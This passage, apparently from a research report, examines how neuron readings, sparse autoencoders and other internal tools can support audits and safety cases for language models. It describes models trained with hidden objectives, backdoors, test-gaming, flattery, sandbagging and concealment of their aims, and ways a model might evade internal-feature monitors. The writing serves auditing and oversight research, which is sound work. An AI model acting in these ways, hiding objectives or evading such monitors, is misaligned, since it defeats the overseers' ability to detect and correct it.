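Suppose the assistant makes a false report in 120 of 400 scenarios, but in only 30 of the 400 after the auditors ablate the 20 neurons. The necessity score is 1 − 30/120 = 0.75. If the auditors instead ablate everything else and 12 false reports remain, the sufficiency score is 12/120 = 0.1, so the neurons depend on the rest of the network for most of their effect. Ablating the neurons lowered the rate of false reports by 22.5 percentage points. If it also lowered the rate of correct bug fixes by 7.5 points, and that is the only control behaviour, specificity is 22.5/(22.5 + 7.5) = 0.75. Adding control behaviours can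 only lower the specificity score or leave it unchanged, so the score means little without a list of the controls used. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the results with those for random sets of units of the same size.

A necessity score of 0.75 could mean that the neurons contribute something to almost every false report, or that they are decisive for three quarters of them and irrelevant to the rest. Barez and colleagues suggest distinguishing these cases by measuring coverage, the fraction of inputs on which the ablation's effect reaches a set minimum.

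Inspecting some of a model's neurons cannot establish an absence claim, which is a claim that the model has no mechanism for a behaviour, because such a claim covers every unit and every input. Barez and colleagues imagine auditors reporting that they found no deception circuit after analysing 30% of a model's computation. If a mechanism depended on a single unit, a random inspection of 30% of the units would miss it with probability 0.7. If it depended on five units, the inspection would miss all of them with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. These figures assume that the auditors recognise every relevant unit they inspect. If half of the relevant units had harmless-looking labels, the probability of recognising none of the five would rise to 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

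Labelling every neuron would not be enough either. The mechanism may be spread over many neurons whose labels all look harmless, and Anthropic notes that whether a feature is concerning may depend on the circuit it belongs to. The mechanism may also be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, in which case it could stay inactive on the whole probing set.

Even explanations of small networks can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as the rotations of a shape. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 what these networks learn. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

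Barez and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report where they looked. For example, an auditor can report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate each component's influence. If the auditor searched the features of a sparse autoencoder, the result applies only to the autoencoder, because the original model may compute the same output differently.

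### From labels to the deployed model

Suppose the auditors want to claim that a monitor on the 20 neurons will catch false test reports in the deployed assistant. This claim depends on five premises:

1. The labels are right.
2. They hold on the inputs the assistant receives in deployment.
3. The neurons affect what the assistant reports.
4. No other units can produce a false report while these neurons are inactive.
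5. The audited weights are the deployed weights.

The auditors can check the labels by using them to predict which new inputs will activate each neuron. Even if the predictions succeed, the neurons may also respond to concepts too rare to appear in the sample. The monitor would then raise false alarms in deployment.

Checking the labels in deployment requires real conversations that cover the languages and lengths users produce. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activity to change its behaviour, often work less well on tasks that differ from those used to derive them. They warn that SAE features and circuits may also be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and that such failures can be silent. If a monitor's neurons stop responding to a concept, its readings look the same as when the concept is absent.

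A monitor that does well on deployment data may still fail on future inputs, and if false reports are rare, even a large sample may contain too few to estimate how often the monitor misses them. The labels can also stop being accurate if the developer uses the monitor in training, because the model may learn to make false reports without activating the neurons. Anthropic's sketch therefore keeps its monitored features out of the training process.

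If ablating the neurons reduces the number of false reports, the neurons affect these reports on the tested inputs, but perhaps because of a concept missing from their labels, such as cheerful language. The auditors can check this by comparing scenarios that differ only in tone with scenarios that differ only in whether the tests ran.

The 30 false reports that remained after ablation suggest that other units can also produce false reports. However, those units may do so only when the 20 neurons are ablated, which wouldn't happen in normal use. The auditors should therefore also count how many of the original 120 false reports occurred while the neurons were inactive. If nine did, the monitor would have missed those nine, and the claim that it catches them all would be wrong.

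If the monitor had missed none, the auditors could test it further with what Anthropic calls a red-blue game. One team trains versions of the model that misbehave while evading detection, and another team tries to catch them. Even if every attempt fails, there may still be mechanisms for evading detection that the attacking team didn't think of, or that arise only in ordinary training.

The auditors can check the weights by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any number in the file does. Matching hashes show that the auditors and the company have the same file, but they don't prove that the company's servers run it, or run it at the same numerical precision.

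The rest of the product matters too, since its instructions and tools determine what inputs the neurons receive. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers don't intend. It was unclear whether "AI model" in the argument meant only the language model or also the memory, tools and safeguards around it. The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, since it relied on the model lacking some capabilities that developers are actively trying to improve.

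### How errors add up

An account that assigns a role to each of the 20 neurons is completely right only if all 20 labels are. If each label is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, this has a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If each of the 20 labels has a 0.95 probability of being right, one will be wrong on average. For the auditors to be 95% confident that all 20 are right, each would need a probability of about 0.997. The 0.95 figure is an assumption and probably generous, given how poorly GPT-4's best labels did in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

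A claim that still holds when a few labels are wrong is safer. The probability that at least 18 of the 20 labels are right is about 0.92, but the auditors then have to show that the conclusion holds when any two labels are wrong.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. They used two methods to combine the components. The product method multiplies the probabilities, as in the calculation above. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. The paper lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong can't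 exceed the sum of the separate chances. For the 20 labels, the second method gives 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, so without information about how the errors are related, the auditors can't rule out that the chance of all 20 labels being right is zero.

Labels borrowed from the same neighbouring unit have correlated errors. Suppose the auditors labelled all 20 neurons by their similarity to one well-studied unit. If that unit's label is wrong, all 20 borrowed labels are wrong too. If this happens with probability 0.04, and each borrowed label is otherwise wrong independently with probability about 0.0104, each label is still right with probability 0.95 overall. The table compares this case with independent errors and with an intermediate case in which four neighbours each supply five labels.

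| | Independent errors | Four shared neighbours | One shared neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that all 20 are right | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Probability that all 20 are wrong | about 10⁻²⁶ | about 0.000003 | 0.04 |

In this example, the estimate of 0.36 is too low when labels share a neighbour. But the errors then come in groups, which is a serious problem if the auditors rely on several labels as backups for one another. Suppose three of the neurons serve as separate alarms and the monitor works as long as at least one of their labels is right. With independent errors, all three labels are wrong with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. If the three neurons share one neighbour, the probability is 0.04, which is 320 times higher.

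When the labels all depend on one neighbour, finding one wrong label also makes the others more likely to be wrong, which it would not do if the errors were independent. The probability that the neighbour's own label is wrong rises to 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the auditors should stop relying on all the borrowed labels until they have rechecked the neighbour's. They should also be cautious about the 0.95 figure if it is based on agreement between the labels, because 20 labels copied from one neighbour will agree whether or not they are right.

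The probabilities of the five premises about the monitor can also be multiplied. If each is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold, the product is exactly the probability that all five hold, even if the premises aren't independent. With 0.95 for each premise, the product is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. If the first premise requires all 20 labels to be right, and each label independently has a 0.95 chance of being right, that premise's probability is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and the product falls to 0.36 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.29.

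### Internal evidence in a safety case

Many engineers in other fields use safety cases to connect test results to a claim about a whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. A typical safety case starts from a top-level claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose an unacceptable risk", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

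Neuron readings belong at the lowest level of a safety case, as evidence for one of the narrower claims. They need an argument that explains why they support that claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for linking a claim directly to evidence without such an argument. For the monitor, the five premises and their checks provide this argument.

Neuron readings should also provide evidence that simpler tests do not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists interpretability as a possible source of evidence for safety cases, but it treats finding scalable methods that outperform black-box tests as an open research problem. Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. In the coding example, a program that checks reports against the assistant's command log would catch false test reports without reading any neurons. Internal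 evidence is more useful where no such record exists, for instance when a model might behave differently because it recognises a test.

Anthropic's sketch addresses such concerns. One of its main claims is that a model could not sabotage the company's work or undermine its oversight without triggering a monitor on the model's internal features. This depends on a narrower claim that the features are good enough to detect concerning reasoning with high probability. The evidence for the narrower claim comes from hypothetical experiments on three models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. In these experiments, some of the monitored features are active in every instance of misbehaviour and inactive in benign situations, and deactivating them prevents the misbehaviour. The features come from a sparse autoencoder or a similar method, but neuron readings would play the same role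 in the argument and need the same tests.

These experiments would support response and causal claims, but the monitor would still fail if it lacked the features needed to detect some kind of misbehaviour. The sketch therefore proposes estimating how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how often a concept must appear before the sparse autoencoder learns a feature for it. Researchers could then train the autoencoder on enough data to capture even a backdoor planted with the minimum number of examples. Anthropic expects that misalignment that nobody planted deliberately would need more examples, and so would also be captured, but it acknowledges that the method might require an impractical number of samples or features. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Anthropic says none of its three sketches fully succeeds. Complete cases of this kind are still new,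 and Anthropic called them "uncharted territory" when it released a pilot report in 2025.

The external review of DeepMind's safety case shows how the strength of evidence depends on the claim. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. DeepMind's evidence was behavioural, but the same test applies to neuron readings. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. The same results gave only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The reviewers graded support in words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

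Still, a numerical example shows why finding nothing is weak evidence of absence. Suppose the auditors start with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden mechanism. They expect to find nothing 95% of the time if no mechanism exists, and 70% of the time if one does, because they inspected only 30% of the model. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a hidden mechanism to

0.1 × 0.70 / (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.076.

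If the search missed a mechanism only 10% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.012. So before relying on a negative result, an auditor should measure how often the search finds mechanisms that other people have planted.

Internal evidence can be more valuable as a second, separate argument. The external reviewers think behavioural tests alone are not enough for high-stakes deployments, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments for one claim might raise confidence in it. If a behavioural argument and an internal one each succeed with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. But if both rely on the same 400 scenarios, both can fail because those scenarios are unrepresentative.

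A safety case also has to change with the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that it should cover the system from development through deployment to retirement, and that someone has to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risks. If the safety case uses neuron readings, the developer has to repeat the checks on them after retraining the model or changing the tools around it.

### The audit record

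Other people can repeat the checks only if the auditors write down what they did, including what went wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that safety documents, especially those written by AI, can look coherent even if nobody understands the system. They propose that decision-makers list what they do not understand and explain whether it matters. They also ask them to identify simplifications that are strictly false but "true enough" for the decision. A neuron's label is often such a simplification, so an audit record should show where it breaks down. For the coding assistant, the record might look like this:

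| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights, numerical precision, system instructions, tools, and the date or change after which the results expire |
| Probing set | 400 English-language scenarios written for the audit, and the assistant's report in each |
| Neighbour measure and threshold | Correlation within each input group, with a threshold of 0.31, which 1% of shuffled searches exceeded; a list of labels that share a neighbour |
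| Unexplained activations | 14% of the neurons' strong activations fit none of their labels |
| Failed tests | The neurons were inactive during nine of 120 false reports; 30 false reports remained after ablation; three labels predicted activity no better than labels of random units |

The record should include searches that the auditors abandoned. If they tested ten neighbour measures and kept the one with the most convincing results, a threshold calculated for a single search is too lenient.

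The last entry is the claim in its narrowest true form, for example: "In this version of the assistant, ablating these 20 neurons reduced false test reports from 120 to 30 in 400 English-language scenarios, and the neurons were active during 111 of the original 120." This is much weaker than claiming that the assistant is honest or that the monitor catches every false report. But another auditor can check it by running the same scenarios, and rerun them on the next version to see whether the result still holds.

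## Internal evidence in audits of deployed language models

No published audit of a deployed language model appears to base its conclusions on neighbouring neurons. When developers report on a model's internals, they usually examine sparse autoencoder features or directions in a layer's activity, or use tools that describe activations in words. Research on single neurons and groups of neurons has produced labels and circuits for open-weight models, but no developer is known to have based a release decision on these labels or circuits. How well other internal evidence has worked is therefore the best guide to what neuron readings could add to an audit.

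### What developers report

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. In its cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate questions that the model's output can't settle, such as whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it or silently reasons about how a grader will score its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so there is nothing to check the tools against. Most examples in the cards accordingly come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

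For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This supports the claim that the representations helped to produce good behaviour on those tests, so there is reason to rely a little less on the model's good test results. It doesn't show how the model would behave if it were completely unaware of being tested, because other representations may also be involved in recognising a test.

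Even a company with full access to its own models relies heavily on conversation to audit them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent, developed for the assessment of Claude 4, that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent elicited behaviours described in the system card, such as the tendency of long conversations to drift towards spiritual themes.

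Anthropic says that its interpretability methods make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Testing this claim requires models with known faults, which researchers usually create by training the faults in on purpose.

### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (March 2025), describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and sometimes give high scores to bad answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents that described many such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this aim.

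Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

People often take the result as evidence for interpretability, but each successful team had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. The training data included documents that described the errors directly, so searching it could be very informative. Four teams are also too few for a firm conclusion about access. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with restricted access.

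Researchers can't repeat such a game with the same people, who now know the answer, so Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents. One of them can chat with the target model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, it used the model's internals to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked it. In tests, the agent that works through conversations found seven of ten behaviours that Anthropic had implanted in other models.

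### Internal tools compared with questioning

For a broader comparison, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

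The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool. Some of the overall success rates were:

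| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the target's internals. Text completion has the target continue a passage outside the chat format. Sampling the user's messages, a technique from Marks and colleagues, makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling forces the target to start its answer with chosen words. For all three, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the target. Without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the benefit came from the number and variety of prompts.

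Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools: sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, a method that decodes the model's predictions from a middle layer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' benefit depended on the target model's training. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

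These averages include honesty steering, which did harm overall because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. Activation oracles and one form of steering were more useful, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

In one case, though, sparse autoencoders seem to have helped a lot. The target model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in only one of 16 investigations when it could only chat with the target. With an autoencoder, it succeeded in eight of 16, after seeing features connected with AI governance and criticism of government. If the autoencoder had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time. But the researchers picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, and chance alone could produce some differences of this size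 among that many. On the same target, the auditor succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with prefilling with a helper model.

In another case, an auditor had relevant labels and still missed the problem. For the model that wrote code to pass particular tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check whether the model was cheating on tests. The labels supported the claim that the features responded to programming problems, but the auditor still had to think of the hypothesis that the model was cheating.

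The choice of inputs may explain some of the other failures. Sheshadri and colleagues collected activations for several of the internal tools on 50 generic prompts, which may not trigger a behaviour that occurs only in special circumstances. One target gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and no internal tool helped find this behaviour. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations.

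Questioning a model can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite Minder and colleagues, whose agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. Auditors need the earlier version of the model to make this comparison.

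### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested tools that examine these internals on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE, runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and has another AI model look for something unexpected in the responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

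In one example, a user's program contained the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses. The original names seem to have caused Gemma to treat the two numbers as the ends of a range.

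These experiments provide questions with known answers. Each question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 at most. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the conversation and the claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools:

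- an activation oracle
- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with written descriptions
- a natural-language autoencoder, which wrote a description of the activation at each chosen token

None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma or for a second target model, Qwen3 8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either. The tools did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better, but misleading or incomplete output cancelled out these gains.

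Most of the output described the two halves of the claim without connecting them. For the randomNum example, a tool might show that Gemma represents the parameter names and the wrong range, but both are already in the conversation the predictor is given. The predictor needs evidence of whether one causes the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

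Auditing tools work better on planted faults than on natural behaviours, partly because a planted fault may activate concepts that seem out of place to an auditor. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word's concept may be active in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

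Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for its answers to questions without them, such as whether a model secretly recognised a test. They accept that nobody needs a tool to predict an experiment they can just run, and that their argument holds only to the extent that the two kinds of question are alike.

Another limit of the test is that the predictor could read activations but not change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment. This rules out ablation, the source of most evidence for causal claims about neurons. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain the missing connection, and that finding it may require the model's weights or circuits. They did not test circuits of raw neurons, so it is unclear whether such circuits would do better.

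Some researchers value internal tools mainly for generating hypotheses that an auditor can then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts paired with untranslated responses. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The sample is small, but it shows that an audit should compare a tool's hypotheses with those a capable model generates without it.

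Asking a model to explain itself cannot replace internal evidence either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved considerably. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the improvement is not evidence that a model was using information about its own internal state.

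### Descriptions for every neuron

The research closest to the methods in the earlier sections comes from Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems. At its launch in 2024, it presented automatic descriptions of neurons, an interface for examining and editing those neurons, and an agent that searches for a behaviour the user specifies.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The neurons are gated and can have negative activations, so each gets one description for its strongest positive activations and another for its strongest negative ones. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive for phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative for places in the Pacific Northwest.

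A language model reads 10 to 20 of the excerpts that activate the neuron most and proposes a description. It does this 25 times. A second model, the simulator, then uses each description to predict the neuron's activations, as in the work of Bills and colleagues, and the method keeps the description that gives the best predictions. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

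On 100 randomly chosen neurons, activations predicted from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator that made these predictions on automatic descriptions. This might have favoured the automatic descriptions, so they repeated the test with a general-purpose model. Both scores fell, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. The human wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so some of the difference may come from the automatic method having more attempts.

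The larger problem for an audit is that the descriptions may not cover the activations that influenced an answer. The scores depend mostly on each neuron's strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues note that neurons with a large influence on an answer can have activations outside that range. An auditor might then give an influential neuron a label that describes different inputs. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, which is expected if those neurons are polysemantic.

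Transluce's interface finds neurons relevant to a user's question, groups those with related meanings, and lets the user strengthen or suppress a whole group. Choi and colleagues report that pilot users found previously unknown misleading associations behind some of Llama's known failures, but that the grouping sometimes missed informative clusters. Grouping neurons by their descriptions also risks combining neurons that respond to the same thing but have opposite effects, such as the GPT-2 Medium neurons that predict years and those that suppress them. Editing such neurons together may cancel out part of the effect.

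Later work from Transluce relies more on how neurons affect the model's output, which is the starting point for the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues. They also tested their method without matched pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and found that neurons were still a good basis for circuits. This matters for audits because real behaviour rarely comes with a matching example that differs in just one respect. *ADAG* (2026) builds on these circuits by keeping the neurons with enough influence on the model's most likely outputs, clustering them by their patterns of influence, and writing a description of each cluster. Of the published methods, this is perhaps the closest to an automated reading of neighbouring neurons, but an audit that used it would still need the tests for claims about what neurons respond to and what they cause.

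*Predictive Concept Decoders* trains an assistant to answer questions about a model's behaviour. One part of the assistant compresses the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the other part answers using only that list and the question, so a person can inspect the concepts the answer was based on.

### How reliable internal evidence can become

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Simple linear probes on a layer's activations did better than probes restricted to autoencoder features. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

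This result counts against one way of dividing up a layer's activity, but not against internal evidence in general, because the probes that performed better also use activations. But probes need labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions are more useful in that situation, which the DeepMind task did not cover.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to give high confidence that an advanced system is not deceptive. Interpretability methods still leave errors and unexplained activity, and failing to find deception doesn't show that it is absent. He nevertheless wants developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because different methods may fail in different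 cases.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the aim to a brain scan for AI models and wrote that Anthropic hoped interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Both think the research is worth doing, and they disagree mainly about how reliable the methods can become in the time available.

Evidence since then fits Nanda's view better. In *AuditBench*, internal tools helped with audits of some models and hindered audits of others. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the tools added nothing beyond what auditors could learn from reading the conversation. But both studies tested particular tools, mostly without tracing circuits, so they are weaker evidence about what better methods could achieve.

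Researchers also disagree about how to find better methods. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post that accompanies the work on concept decoders, contrasts Nanda's "pragmatic" approach, which judges interpretability by measurable progress on safety tasks, with Leo Gao's "ambitious" approach, which aims at a complete understanding of networks from the bottom up. The post argues that the pragmatic approach pays too little attention to how a model's parts combine, and that the ambitious one is very indirect and may be impossible. It proposes training AI assistants to do the interpretation.

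That would make large models easier to examine, but auditors would then have to trust the assistant. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders are also trained to interpret activations, and they didn't improve predictions of natural behaviour. Even if an assistant predicts behaviour well in training, auditors still need to test it on behaviour whose cause is known from other experiments, and compare it with a predictor that sees only the conversation.

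### What outside auditors can see

All these methods need more access than an ordinary user has. The table shows roughly what each further level of access makes possible:

| Access | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Chat | Questions, edited prompts and counts of how often a behaviour occurs |
| Control of the raw prompt | Text completion, prefilling and sampling the user's messages |
| Activations | Probes, correlations between neurons, and features from an existing autoencoder |
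| Weights | Contribution vectors, circuits and ablation |
| Training data and earlier versions | Searches for the source of a behaviour and comparisons from before and after training |

Outside auditors of closed models often have only the first level of access or part of the second, so they can't measure whether two neurons are correlated or check a developer's neuron labels. This is one reason so much independent work uses Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose weights are public. A developer could give auditors some of the benefits of access to the weights without handing them over, for example by running the auditors' code on its own computers and returning the results. The auditors would then need assurance that the developer ran the code on the right model and returned all the results.

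Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315, 2026) requires annual audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. An auditor could probably do much of that work from documents and interviews, without examining a model's activations.

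Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's right of access as covering "all materials reasonably necessary to perform the audit". Whether this includes weights and activations would depend on what the audit requires. If a developer's published safety framework relied on a monitor of internal features, the auditor would have a stronger case for testing the monitor directly. The developer may impose security measures, such as limits on taking notes or copying material.

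The public may learn little about such tests. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.
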